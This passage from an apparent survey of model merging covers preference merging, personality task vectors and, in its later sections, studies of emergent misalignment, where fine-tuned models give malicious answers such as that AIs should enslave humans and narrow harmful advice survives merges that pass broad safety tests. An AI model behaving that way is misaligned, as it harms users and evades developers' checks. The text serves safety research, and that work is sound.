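In the example, M = 4 and Δ = 500, so the bound is 45, which equals the gap between −80 and −125. If the rewards have the same curvature, M is 1 and the shortfall disappears. A rule that gave each weight its own share could also remove the shortfall, but it would require estimating billions of curvatures, which is hard.

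All this assumes that training has maximized each copy's reward. The language models in *Rewarded soups* probably didn't reach that point, because they went through their data only once or twice, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. It also assumes that preferences can be represented as a weighted sum of rewards, which Rame and colleagues acknowledge is not true of every kind of human preference. Whether utilities should be added at all is a question for decision theory.

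### Preferences that the user selects

In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) let the user choose which preferences to combine. They trained six copies of Tulu-7B, one for each preference in three opposed pairs: simple or expert, concise or thorough, and friendly or unfriendly. Each merge averaged three copies, one from each pair, which gives eight combinations. No merge contained two opposites, so the experiment shows how well compatible preferences combine.

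The main baseline was a single model trained on all eight combinations, with the desired preferences stated in its prompt. On 50 test questions, GPT-4 preferred the merges in 53.0% of the comparisons that were not ties, but human raters preferred them in only 43.8%. The judge compared two answers on each of the three preferences, and the answer with more wins won the comparison. An answer could therefore win by being simpler and friendlier, even if it was not concise as requested.

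### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Song and Zheng (2026) list preference alignment among the main uses of merging. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison between merging and joint training, using three aims that developers commonly set for assistants: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

Yang and colleagues started from two models that already followed instructions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and trained five copies of each. Three copies each learned from data on a single aim. A fourth learned from data on helpfulness and honesty, and a fifth from data on helpfulness and harmlessness. The training method, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. They then merged all five copies of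 each model, using thirteen merging rules. For comparison, they trained single models on pooled data selected in three ways. The best selection method, Hummer, limits the measured conflict between datasets.

The merging rule TSVM splits each layer's changes into separate directions, ranked by strength, and keeps the strongest. It makes the directions from different copies perpendicular before adding them, to reduce interference. Yang and colleagues built another rule, RESM, on TSVM. Within each layer, RESM gives more weight to copies with a greater number of unusually large changes, and it lets the number of directions vary between layers. Like TIES, it uses the size of a change to measure its importance.

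The helpfulness score averages eight tests, mostly of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, so it measures skill more than disposition. The honesty score is the share of 500 prompts that the model answers without making things up. The harmlessness score averages Salad-Bench, which counts safe replies to harmful prompts, and OR-Bench, which counts answers to harmless prompts that look harmful. The last column in the tables is the average relative gain over the ancestor on the three aims. Higher is better throughout.

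| Llama-3-8B | Helpfulness | Honesty | Salad-Bench | OR-Bench | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 | – |
| Helpfulness copy | 59.6 | 55.0 | 89.8 | 42.1 | 5.3% |
| Honesty copy | 59.0 | 54.7 | 92.2 | 22.0 | −0.3% |
| Harmlessness copy | 58.8 | 53.3 | 92.4 | 27.9 | 0.5% |
| Joint training (Hummer) | 60.4 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 | 10.2% |
| Weight averaging | 59.6 | 57.8 | 91.7 | 41.5 | 7.4% |
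| Task arithmetic | 58.8 | 57.3 | 91.4 | 28.3 | 2.8% |
| TIES | 58.8 | 54.3 | 89.1 | 29.1 | 0.5% |
| TSVM | 59.3 | 56.2 | 89.4 | 67.8 | 13.0% |
| RESM | 59.6 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 | 15.0% |

| Mistral-7B | Helpfulness | Honesty | Salad-Bench | OR-Bench | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 41.7 | 62.2 | 78.1 | 74.7 | – |
| Helpfulness copy | 42.5 | 60.6 | 74.8 | 80.7 | 0.4% |
| Honesty copy | 40.6 | 65.2 | 84.0 | 60.8 | −1.0% |
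| Harmlessness copy | 41.9 | 59.0 | 85.4 | 69.5 | −1.1% |
| Joint training (Hummer) | 42.5 | 62.1 | 81.9 | 75.3 | 1.5% |
| Weight averaging | 42.4 | 60.6 | 81.5 | 72.9 | 0.0% |
| Task arithmetic | 42.6 | 61.0 | 83.9 | 71.0 | 0.6% |
| TIES | 42.4 | 58.7 | 82.2 | 81.1 | 1.0% |
| TSVM | 43.0 | 61.1 | 83.3 | 78.5 | 2.5% |
| RESM | 43.2 | 61.5 | 84.3 | 80.3 | 3.4% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that merging is a good alternative to mixing data, and the best merge had the highest overall gain on both models. But the three simplest merging rules all scored below the best joint training. The study also tested thirteen merging rules and only three ways of selecting data, so merging had more chances to produce the highest score.

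The overall gain on Llama-3 comes mostly from OR-Bench. RESM raised the share of harmless prompts answered from 27% to 69%, while safe replies to harmful prompts fell slightly. Being willing to answer harmless questions is valuable, but one could just as well count it as helpfulness. If harmlessness meant only the Salad-Bench score, the same formula would give RESM an overall gain of 2.9%, joint training 2.5% and plain averaging 3.3%. (There is also a slip in the published figures. The two harmlessness scores for Hummer average 71.1, not the 73.2 behind its total, so its gain on Llama-3 should apparently be 9.0%.)

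Honesty results differed between the two models. On Llama-3, RESM scored higher than any of the five copies. On Mistral, honesty training had raised the score from the ancestor's 62.2 to 65.2, but all thirteen merges scored below the ancestor, between 56.1 and 61.8. Joint training stayed almost level with the ancestor, at about 62. The test is small, and a single score has a standard error of roughly two points, so the gaps between individual merging rules mean little. It is harder to dismiss as noise that all thirteen merges scored below the ancestor, although their errors are not independent because they share the same copies and test.

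Yang and colleagues describe honesty and harmlessness training as weakening each other. The separate scores show that, on both models, the honesty copy gave more safe replies to harmful prompts than the ancestor did but also refused more harmless prompts. The copies may also learn competing versions of helpfulness, since all the preference data rewards it to some degree. Yang and colleagues suggest this as a reason why merging did worse than joint training on helpfulness for Llama-3.

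They also compared merging with training one model on three preference datasets in succession. With sequential training, Llama-3's honesty score rose to 56.0 after the first stage, which covered helpfulness and honesty, fell to 52.2 after the second, which covered helpfulness and harmlessness, and ended at 53.2. The RESM merge scored 54.5 on honesty. Llama-3's overall gain was 14.6% with merging and 12.2% with sequential training. Mistral's gains were 2.8% and 0.4%, respectively.

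### Whether a merge serves both aims in one reply

A model that combines two preferences might trade one off against the other or find replies that satisfy both. It is hard to tell which has happened from average scores. Yang and colleagues tested each aim on its own prompts, so a merged model could score well on honesty and harmlessness without being tested on any prompt where the two conflict.

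The news summaries in *Rewarded soups* are better evidence, because both rewards scored the same outputs. Rame and colleagues print the summaries of one article, about vigilante mobs in Malawi, for eleven mixing weights. The copy trained for completeness includes so much that its sentence breaks off. The copy trained for faithfulness writes only "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death." At λ = 0.4, the merge produces a finished sentence with the number of deaths and the no-go zones declared by the UN and the US embassy, which seems to serve both aims. But in the summaries between 0.5 and 0.7, the mobs arrest suspected vampires, while at 0.9 the authorities make the arrests, so some of the merges may have the facts wrong. This is only one example, and the individual summaries have no reported scores.

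Because small weight changes have roughly additive effects, the output of an average is approximately the average of the copies' outputs, which helps to explain when a merge can find such replies. For a language model, the outputs are scores for each possible next word, and a higher score means a higher probability. Suppose a user asks whether a poem is any good, and the ancestor has one copy trained for kindness and another trained for candour. The scores for the first word of the reply, invented for illustration, might be these:

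| First word | Kind copy | Candid copy | Equal merge | Probability in the merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 4 | 0 | 2 | 21% |
| Partly | 3 | 3 | 3 | 58% |
| No | 0 | 4 | 2 | 21% |

Each copy scores another word higher than "Partly" and would answer "Partly" only 27% of the time. The merged model gives that answer most often because both copies score it fairly highly. But if both had given "Partly" a score of 0, the merged model would answer "Yes" 47% of the time, "No" 47% of the time and "Partly" only 6%. Averaged over many poems, its replies would then look moderately kind and moderately candid, though nearly every one would sacrifice one aim to the other.

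Telling these cases apart would require prompts on which the copies prefer incompatible replies. An evaluator would score each of the merged model's replies on both aims and report the share that do well on both. A jointly trained model would be a demanding comparison, because training on the mixed reward can reinforce a good reply that both separate copies scored poorly, which averaging the copies' scores cannot do.

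## Personality traits added, combined and subtracted

Jang and colleagues did not merge copies with opposite preferences, such as friendly and unfriendly. The Big Five, a standard description of human personality, provides a set of opposites by rating people from low to high on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low). In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) trained one copy for each end of each scale, then added, combined and subtracted the copies' task vectors.

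All ten copies started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and each was trained on 10,000 dialogues that showed a high or low level of one trait. To score a model, Sun and colleagues told it to imagine being a real person and asked it the 44 items of a personality questionnaire as interview questions, such as "Are you outgoing, sociable?" GPT-4o then rated the answers from 1 to 5. Ten people rated 400 of the same answers and largely agreed with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.92). Sun and colleagues also had each model write a 300-word description of itself and used a program to count the kinds of words in it. Both methods measure how a model presents itself in conversation, not what it values.

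| Questionnaire score | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High copy | 5.00 | 4.89 | 4.48 | 4.69 | 4.38 |
| Ancestor | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| Low copy | 2.06 | 2.02 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 2.20 |

Every copy moved in the intended direction, though by very different amounts. For example, the ancestor was already agreeable, so the copy trained for low agreeableness had much further to move than the copy trained for high agreeableness.

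### Scaling a single trait

The simplest test adds a multiple of one vector to the ancestor, giving θ₀ + λτ, where λ = 1 produces the fine-tuned copy. Sun and colleagues tried twenty values of λ from 0.1 to 2.0 for each vector, and the correlation between λ and the trait scores was above 0.9. When λ was below 1, the model's personality lay between the ancestor's and the copy's, and when λ was above 1, it was more extreme than the copy's.

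The questionnaire has little room to show this exaggeration. Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9 across all values of λ, which is only about 0.2 points past the two copies' scores at each end. The exaggeration is clearer in the written self-descriptions. With the low-agreeableness vector at λ = 1, the model wrote that it was only interested in people who could help it achieve its goal. At λ = 2, it called the reader a pawn and promised to discard them "like the trash you are". Its ability to follow instructions stayed about the same throughout.

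### Five traits at once

Sun and colleagues then added together one vector for each of the five traits, all multiplied by the same coefficient λ. Choosing high or low for each trait gives 32 combinations, so four values of λ from 0.1 to 0.4 gave 128 models. They did not raise λ further because instruction-following got worse once the five coefficients summed to more than 2.

The table gives the correlation between a trait's intended and measured strength, averaged over the five traits. For comparison, Sun and colleagues prompted the unmerged ancestor with five adjectives per trait, strengthened with "very" or weakened with "a bit". They repeated everything on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

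| Method | Llama, questionnaire | Llama, word use | Qwen, questionnaire | Qwen, word use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 0.575 | 0.180 | 0.548 | 0.192 |
| Task arithmetic with DARE | 0.646 | 0.304 | 0.613 | 0.242 |
| TIES | 0.577 | 0.209 | 0.313 | 0.103 |
| TIES with DARE | 0.623 | 0.282 | 0.608 | 0.248 |
| Prompting | 0.834 | 0.289 | 0.883 | 0.364 |

These correlations measure how closely the scores follow the setting, not how far the scores move, so they don't measure retention. All the merges followed the setting less closely than the single-trait models did, and on the questionnaire they did worse than a plain prompt.

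Sun and colleagues attribute the fall in correlation from 0.9 to 0.575 to interference between overlapping vectors. But some of the fall may come from the narrower range of λ, because the same scatter in the scores hides a small effect more than a large one. If a trait score rose in a straight line with λ, with constant scatter, and the correlation were 0.95 for λ from −2 to 2 (counting the low vectors as negative), it would be only 0.57 for λ from −0.4 to 0.4. Real scores flatten near 1 and 5, so this example probably overstates the effect, but it shows that the fall does not measure interference alone. The narrower range also makes the comparison with prompting uneven, since the prompts ran up to full strength.

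DARE, which randomly drops entries from the vectors, raised the average for task arithmetic on both measures and both models. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that dropping entries reduces interference, but the reason it would do so is not obvious, since it leaves conflicts in place on average. Sun and colleagues also chose the drop rate by testing which rates gave high correlations, which favours DARE somewhat.

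### Why opposite vectors do not cancel

If training for high extraversion simply reversed what training for low extraversion does, the two task vectors would have a cosine similarity of −1. In fact, Sun and colleagues report similarities above 0.3 across all ten vectors, opposites included. Take two opposite vectors h and l, scaled to length 1, with a cosine of 0.3. Then

‖h + l‖² = 1 + 1 + 2 · 0.3 = 2.6,

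so their sum has length 1.61. Perfect opposites would sum to zero, and even perpendicular vectors only to 1.41.

The vectors h and l have a shared part c = (h + l)/2 and a contrast d = (h − l)/2, so that h = c + d and l = c − d. The shared part has length 0.81 and the contrast 0.59. Adding h and l cancels the contrast and doubles the shared part, so the opposite traits may cancel, at least roughly, while everything else the two copies learned adds up. According to Sun and colleagues, the shared part includes conversational structure and ways of expressing emotion, which all ten sets of dialogues taught.

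Sun and colleagues never merged the high and low copies for the same trait, so the scores of such a merge can only be estimated. If the effects on the scores added exactly, an equal average of the two agreeableness copies would score 3.01, halfway between them, and an equal average of the two neuroticism copies would score 3.29. The ancestor scored 4.24 on agreeableness and 2.57 on neuroticism, so averaging opposites would produce a middling personality rather than restore the original one.

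The shared part may also explain why the five vectors could be scaled so little when combined. At λ = 0.4, each trait is added at 0.4 of its strength, but the part common to all five is added at 5 × 0.4 = 2. Sun and colleagues scaled no single vector by more than 2, and instruction-following began to decline just beyond that level.

### Subtracting a trait

Subtraction seemed to remove a behaviour cleanly when Ilharco and colleagues used it to make GPT-2, a much smaller model, less toxic. Sun and colleagues wanted to reverse a trait rather than just reduce it, so that subtracting introversion would produce extraversion. They subtracted each vector from the ancestor at full strength (λ = −1).

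| Questionnaire score | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| Ancestor minus high vector | 2.28 | 2.76 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
| Ancestor minus low vector | 3.44 | 3.22 | 2.75 | 3.60 | 1.75 |

They write that subtracting a high-trait vector lowered the score and subtracting a low-trait vector raised it. Their numbers contradict the second claim, because all ten scores are below the ancestor's, although subtracting the low-trait vector lowered extraversion by a negligible 0.05.

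The vectors do contain some information about direction. For every trait, subtracting the low vector left a higher score than subtracting the high one, by between 0.45 and 1.40 points. But a general fall in scores outweighs this difference. On openness, for example, subtracting the high vector lowered the score by 1.96 and subtracting the low vector lowered it by 0.80. The average fall was 1.38, and each result was only 0.58 from that average.

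Sun and colleagues noticed that the models' answers now included disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings", and they suggest that subtraction also removes general conversational ability. This could explain the pattern in the scores, because GPT-4o was instructed to give a 1 when a trait was absent, and a model that denies having feelings may therefore score low on every trait. A neuroticism score of 1.30 may reflect such denials rather than calmness.

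Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, tested whether shared parts spoil subtraction. They compared a toxicity vector for LLaMA-2-7B with the vectors of seven unrelated fine-tuned models, trained on subjects such as physics and Roman history, and removed the directions they had in common. Subtracting the whole vector lowered toxicity from 79.1 to 73.1 on one test and from 51.4 to 17.3 on another, while the average score on four general tests fell from 35.9 to 31.5. Subtracting only the part unique to toxicity lowered the two toxicity scores to 32.1 and 5.9 and left the general average between 34 and 35.

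Subtracting several whole vectors at once does more damage. Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, used the same ancestor as Sun and colleagues, with vectors for evil, making things up and sycophancy. A prompt urged the model to show each trait, and a language model scored how strongly it did so from 0 to 100. Subtracting one vector at a time lowered evil from 95 to 9, making things up from 98 to 26, and sycophancy from 92 to 32, and barely changed accuracy on school mathematics problems. Subtracting all three lowered mathematics accuracy from 77% to 33%. Sycophancy fell further, to 6, but making things up rose back to 45.

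An obvious remedy is to subtract a contrast such as τ_high − τ_low, in which the shared part cancels. Sun and colleagues did not try this, and Perin and colleagues got mixed results with contrasts. They tested contrastive weight steering, an existing method that uses the difference between copies trained on opposite behaviours. Subtracting its vector for evil cut the evil score to 2 without lowering mathematics accuracy, but subtracting its vector for making things up reduced mathematics accuracy to 0.3%. Perin and colleagues' own method needs no fine-tuning. It compares the ancestor's hidden states when a prompt encourages a trait and when a prompt discourages it, then converts the difference into a change of weights. Subtracting the changes for all three traits brought every trait score below 2, with mathematics accuracy at 79%. On Qwen, however, the same subtraction lowered mathematics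 accuracy from 79% to 70%.

The effect of subtraction also depends on its strength. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) measured this for skills in image classifiers. At half strength, subtraction lowered accuracy by 23.0 points on the targeted task and by at most 1.7 points on two others. At full strength, it lowered accuracy by 35.2 points on the targeted task and by up to 6.7 on the others. Beyond that, accuracy on all three tasks fell together. Sun and colleagues tested only full strength, so a weaker subtraction might have preserved more of the model's conversational ability.

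### What a questionnaire score shows

The agreement between GPT-4o and the human raters shows that GPT-4o read the answers correctly, but it does not show that the answers reveal a disposition. A disposition should be fairly stable, and Ma, Zhang and Weng report in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* that questionnaire scores are highly sensitive to small changes in the wording of a prompt or in the role that the model plays.

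The prompting results raise a similar doubt. A prompt that calls the model "very outgoing" nearly supplies the answer to a question about whether it is outgoing, which may be why prompting did so well on the questionnaire. On word use, where the prompt suggests the answer less directly, its lead over the best merge disappeared on Llama and shrank on Qwen. But word counts are also a crude measure. Sun and colleagues averaged several counts for each trait without reversing any of them, so negative emotion words raise the agreeableness score just as polite words do.

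An edit may change a trait greatly on one test and hardly at all on another. Perin and colleagues' own method lowered the sycophancy score from 92 to 15 when a prompt urged the model to flatter. The same edit lowered scores by only 3 to 8 points on separate tests of deference to users' opinions about language research, philosophy and politics.

Sun and colleagues also compared the hidden states of the ancestor and its ten copies on mathematics problems and found no significant differences. They conclude that the training left general reasoning intact. But a conscientious person is careful when doing mathematics as well as in interviews, so the finding could also mean that the copies learned to talk conscientiously and little else. A better test would be to count how often each copy checks its work or leaves a task unfinished.

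### Traits carried into other copies

Sun and colleagues also added the personality vectors to copies of the same ancestor that had learned something else. One copy had been trained to role-play various characters, and they merged it with a trait as θ₀ + 0.6 τ_character + 1.4 τ_trait. The high-extraversion vector raised Beethoven's extraversion score from 2.4 to 3.9. When asked as Beethoven whether he was ever shy, the merged model answered, "I am a genius. I am Beethoven," whereas the role-playing copy had recalled an isolated childhood.

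In at least some replies, the trait and the character combined well. With the low-conscientiousness vector, Voldemort said "Plans are for the weak" instead of boasting about his meticulous plans, which made him less conscientious but still recognisable.

The vectors came from English dialogues, but the high-extraversion vector also worked in models fine-tuned for Korean and Chinese, again with weights of 1.4 for the trait and 0.6 for the language. It raised the Korean model's score from 3.15 to 4.44 and the Chinese model's from 2.25 to 3.75. Even with the trait weighted at 1.4, these gains are 77% and 89% of the 1.68-point difference between the English high-extraversion copy and the ancestor. The low-extraversion vector had almost no effect, lowering the scores by 0.15 and 0.12, compared with 0.85 in English.

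The vectors transfer across languages, which suggests that they hold more than English phrases. Sun and colleagues propose that the ancestor already represents the Big Five traits and that fine-tuning mainly brings them out. In support, they found that when they prompted the ancestor to take on a personality, its hidden states closely resembled those of a copy fine-tuned for the same personality, with a cosine similarity above 0.90. If they are right, these traits may be an easy case for merging, given what Rahamim and colleagues found about prior knowledge.

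## A harmful disposition held by both copies, by one, or by neither

Each of the personality copies learned a trait displayed in its training dialogues. Fine-tuning can also give a model a disposition that its training data never shows. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The resulting copy wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, for example that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of these questions, it gave such answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

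Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. It differs from a loss of safety training, because copies fine-tuned on insecure code typically still refused explicit harmful requests. It also did not appear when the users in the training data had asked for flawed code, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent behind the answers matters as well as their content. Other researchers have produced the effect by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports tips, with misaligned answers at rates of up to 40%.

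Emergent misalignment is a good test for merging because two copies can learn different narrow behaviours and still share the broad one. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) used it to compare merges in which both copies have the disposition with merges in which only one does. For the case in which neither copy has much of the behaviour, they used a different experiment, on a skill. All their evidence is about behaviour on tests. Betley and colleagues describe the misalignment as diffuse and not directed at a goal, so whether it survives merging is little evidence about values.

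### Measuring the narrow and the broad behaviour

Zhou and Rodolà used publicly released adapters for two ancestors, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each ancestor had one adapter trained on bad medical advice and another trained on risky financial advice. An adapter leaves the original weights fixed, so the change it adds is the copy's task vector.

Eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world or how to make money quickly, test for broad misalignment. Eight more measure the narrow behaviour by moving the same situations into the domain of the training data, so that a bored user becomes one who is bored in a hospital or a bank. The medical questions came with the released adapters. Zhou and Rodolà wrote the financial ones, and they advise readers to treat the medical results as the primary evidence.

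A language model scores every answer for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as coherent if its coherence score is at least 50, and as misaligned if it is coherent and its alignment score is below 30. The misalignment rate is the share of coherent answers that are misaligned. Both ancestors have a misalignment rate of zero on both sets of questions, so retention needs no baseline correction. A second judge from another developer largely agreed with the first on which answers were misaligned (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). One person rated 62 answers and agreed with the first judge on 90% of them.

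The merged model has the weights

θ = θ₀ + (1 − λ)τ₁ + λτ₂′,

where τ₁ belongs to the misaligned copy, λ is the partner's share, and τ₂′ is the partner's task vector after rescaling. In each module of the network, Zhou and Rodolà scaled the partner's change to the same length as the misaligned copy's change. Without this step, λ would mean something different for every partner. If the partner's task vector were ten times as long, for example, a 10% share would contribute a change of length 1.0 against the copy's 0.9.

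### When both copies are misaligned

The table shows how much of the broad misalignment remained after merging one misaligned copy with the other, and after merging it with a benign adapter trained on an unrelated task.

| Ancestor and partner | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misaligned partner | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
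| Qwen, benign partner | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama, misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% | 91% |
| Llama, benign partner | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% | 0% |

The rows use different baselines. With a misaligned partner, 100% means the weighted mean of the two copies' rates, but with a benign partner it appears to mean the original copy's own rate. If the benign merge on Qwen were also measured against the weighted mean, it would score 87% at λ = 0.1, almost the same as the 89% for the misaligned partner. At λ = 0.4 it would score 17%, compared with 96% for the misaligned partner, so the main result holds with either baseline.

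A disposition held by both copies may survive merging for the same reason that the conversational habits shared by all the personality vectors did. If the two task vectors have a common part that produces the broad misalignment, averaging them equally keeps that part at full strength and halves only the separate parts for medical and financial advice.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) gives some direct evidence for such a common part. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned three copies of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and looked for the attention heads (components that pass information between positions in a text) that contributed most to the misalignment. Out of 368 candidates, three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Replacing the outputs of each copy's top five heads with the ancestor's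 lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 39% to 23% in the medical copy, 51% to 13% in the financial copy and 42% to 11% in the sports copy. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers had much less effect.

Haseeb and Tahir also moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one copy to another. The transplanted outputs restored, on average, between 59% and 119% of the heads' own effect on how strongly the copy preferred harmful answers to harmless ones. These tests used only nine prompts, and the answers used to locate the heads all came from the medical copy, which may have made the copies look more alike than they are.

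The misalignment that both copies share may come largely from their common ancestor. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's hidden states on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on those questions afterwards. If the ancestor determines how the misalignment spreads, separately trained copies will tend to acquire similar versions of it, and merging will preserve what they share.

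### When only one copy is misaligned

When a misaligned copy is merged in equal parts with a benign one, the merged model contains half of the misaligned copy's task vector but shows only about 1% of its broad misalignment. The narrow behaviour also fades, but more slowly. For the medical copy on Qwen at λ = 0.4, 10% of the broad misalignment and 37% of the harmful medical advice remained.

Zhou and Rodolà compared how much of the narrow behaviour and how much of the broad misalignment survived merging, using four misaligned copies at seven mixing weights. The narrow behaviour survived significantly better in 22 of the 28 cases, and the broad misalignment never did. On Llama, partners trained on mathematics and on information retrieval gave the same pattern. A partner made of random numbers also gave this pattern, although the size of the gap varied. When the random partner had a quarter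 share of the merge, the medical copies kept 38% of the broad misalignment and 67% of the narrow behaviour on Qwen, and 36% and 56% on Llama. The financial copies kept 60% and 68% on Llama, but the two figures were nearly equal on Qwen, at 87% and 88%.

This order matters for safety testing. Suppose a copy gives misaligned answers to 30% of general questions and 60% of medical ones. With the retention found on Qwen at λ = 0.4, the merged model would give misaligned answers to 3% of general questions and 22% of medical ones. A developer who tested only for broad misalignment might well release it, even though it would still give harmful advice on about one in five medical questions.

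Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, found the same order when they diluted the training data instead of the weights. They trained six copies on an even mix of bad advice and ordinary chat. Only one became broadly misaligned, but all six still behaved harmfully within their own domains.

Zhou and Rodolà conclude from the gap that the network encodes the two behaviours differently, with more redundancy for the narrow one. A simpler possibility is that training pushes the narrow behaviour well past the point at which harmful answers become likely, so merging must undo more of the change before they become unlikely again. Suppose the log-odds of a harmful answer (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of a harmless one) are −5 + 5(1 − λ) for general questions and −5 + 8(1 − λ) for medical ones. The undiluted copy then gives harmful answers 50% and 95% of the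 time. At λ = 0.4 it gives them 12% and 45% of the time, so retention is 24% for the broad behaviour and 47% for the narrow one, even though merging has removed the same 40% of the trained change from both. Zhou and Rodolà did rule out a related explanation, that the gap depends on the judge's cut-off scores. When they moved the cut-offs up and down, the narrow behaviour still survived significantly better in 19 to 22 of the 28 cases, with no reversals. But that test doesn't address the possibility described here, in which the gap comes from how the model's probability of giving a harmful answer varies with its log-odds.

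Matching the lengths is also artificial, so Zhou and Rodolà repeated some merges without rescaling the partner. With the mathematics adapter, the gap remained at all five mixing weights they tried. With the retrieval adapter, which makes the model behave much more safely, a 10% share removed both the broad and the narrow behaviour. The mixing weight alone is therefore not enough to predict how much harm will remain. The arithmetic is the same for harmful and useful dispositions, so the effects of refusal training that only one copy received could fade in the same way, and averaging over many copies would dilute them further.

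### Merging rules and missing weights

The merging rule made a large difference. The figures below show how much of the broad misalignment (before the slash) and the narrow behaviour (after it) was retained with a benign partner at λ = 0.2.

| Merging rule | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the task vectors | 55% / 70% | 44% / 69% |
| DARE | 56% / 76% | 43% / 69% |
| Keeping only the largest entries | 40% / 70% | 37% / 61% |
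| DARE followed by TIES | 39% / 59% | 33% / 49% |
| TIES | 26% / 50% | 14% / 36% |

The plain weighted sum and DARE generally preserved the most of both behaviours. TIES and its combination with DARE usually preserved the least, even though TIES is meant to protect what each copy learned. At an equal mix, every rule left almost nothing of either behaviour. Someone trying to remove a harmful disposition might welcome the losses under TIES, but the same losses would be unwelcome for a useful disposition.

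Zhou and Rodolà also deleted parts of a misaligned copy's task vector without merging it. On Qwen, keeping only the largest quarter of the entries preserved 74% of the broad misalignment and 86% of the narrow behaviour. Trimming small entries, the first step of TIES, is therefore unlikely to explain the losses under TIES. The second step seems a more likely cause, since it can discard large entries when the partner's entries have the opposite sign.

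Keeping a random quarter of the task vector's entries preserved nothing. Across five deletion rates, the narrow behaviour survived random deletion better than the broad misalignment in all 30 comparisons, and the difference was significant in 24. With 60% of the entries left, Qwen kept roughly 30% of the narrow behaviour, while the broad misalignment never exceeded about 10% on either model. Zhou and Rodolà take this as a direct measurement of redundancy, with the task vector carrying the narrow behaviour in several overlapping ways and the broad one in fewer.

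But random deletion also shortens the task vector. DARE compensates by enlarging the surviving entries, and Zhou and Rodolà do not mention doing so in this test. Without that correction, keeping a random 75% of the entries has the same expected effect on the weights as multiplying the whole vector by 0.75. The results look very much like the effect of shrinking the vector. On Qwen, keeping 75% of the entries preserved 48% of the broad misalignment, while merging with a 25% share for the benign partner preserved 51%. Keeping half the entries preserved 1%, as did an equal mix. The deletion test may therefore have measured the same dilution as the merges. Repeating it with rescaled entries would show whether redundancy has a separate effect.

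### An ability that only joint training produced

For the case where neither copy has much of the behaviour, Zhou and Rodolà used activation oracles, which Karvonen and colleagues had introduced. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. Its input includes those states and a question, such as whether the text that produced them is positive in tone.

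One parent oracle had been trained to answer yes-or-no questions about texts, and the other to answer questions about the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. A third oracle had been trained on both tasks together. Zhou and Rodolà then tested all of them on a task that none had been trained for, which Karvonen and colleagues had used to test their own oracles. The oracle had to name a secret word from the hidden states of a model that had been trained to give hints about the word without ever saying it.

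On Qwen3-8B, neither parent named the secret word in more than 9.5% of cases. The merges scored between 6.2% and 12.6%, depending on the merging rule and the weights, and the jointly trained oracle scored 23.7%. The best merge reached 53% of the oracle's score on secret words and 84% of its above-chance accuracy on the yes-or-no questions.

Zhou and Rodolà explain the shortfall geometrically. Any weighted sum of the parents' task vectors has the form ατ₁ + βτ₂, and all such sums lie in a single plane. The joint oracle's task vector, τ_J, need not lie in that plane. The closest any weighted merge can come to it is the point that minimises

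‖τ_J − ατ₁ − βτ₂‖²,

which is the projection of τ_J onto the plane. In three dimensions, suppose the parents' vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the joint vector is (1, 1, 2). The best merge is (1, 1, 0). Its squared length is 2 and that of the joint vector is 6, so the merge captures a third of the joint change. The missing part, (0, 0, 2), is out of reach whatever values α and β take.

For the real oracles, the best weighted sum captured 37% of the joint vector's squared length on Qwen3-8B and 30% on Gemma-2-9B-IT. Choosing separate values of α and β for every module raised this only to 40% and 33%. Because the parents' vectors were almost perpendicular, with cosines of 0.08 and 0.04, Zhou and Rodolà argue that the shortfall comes from the limited range of vectors the merge can produce, not from interference between the parents.

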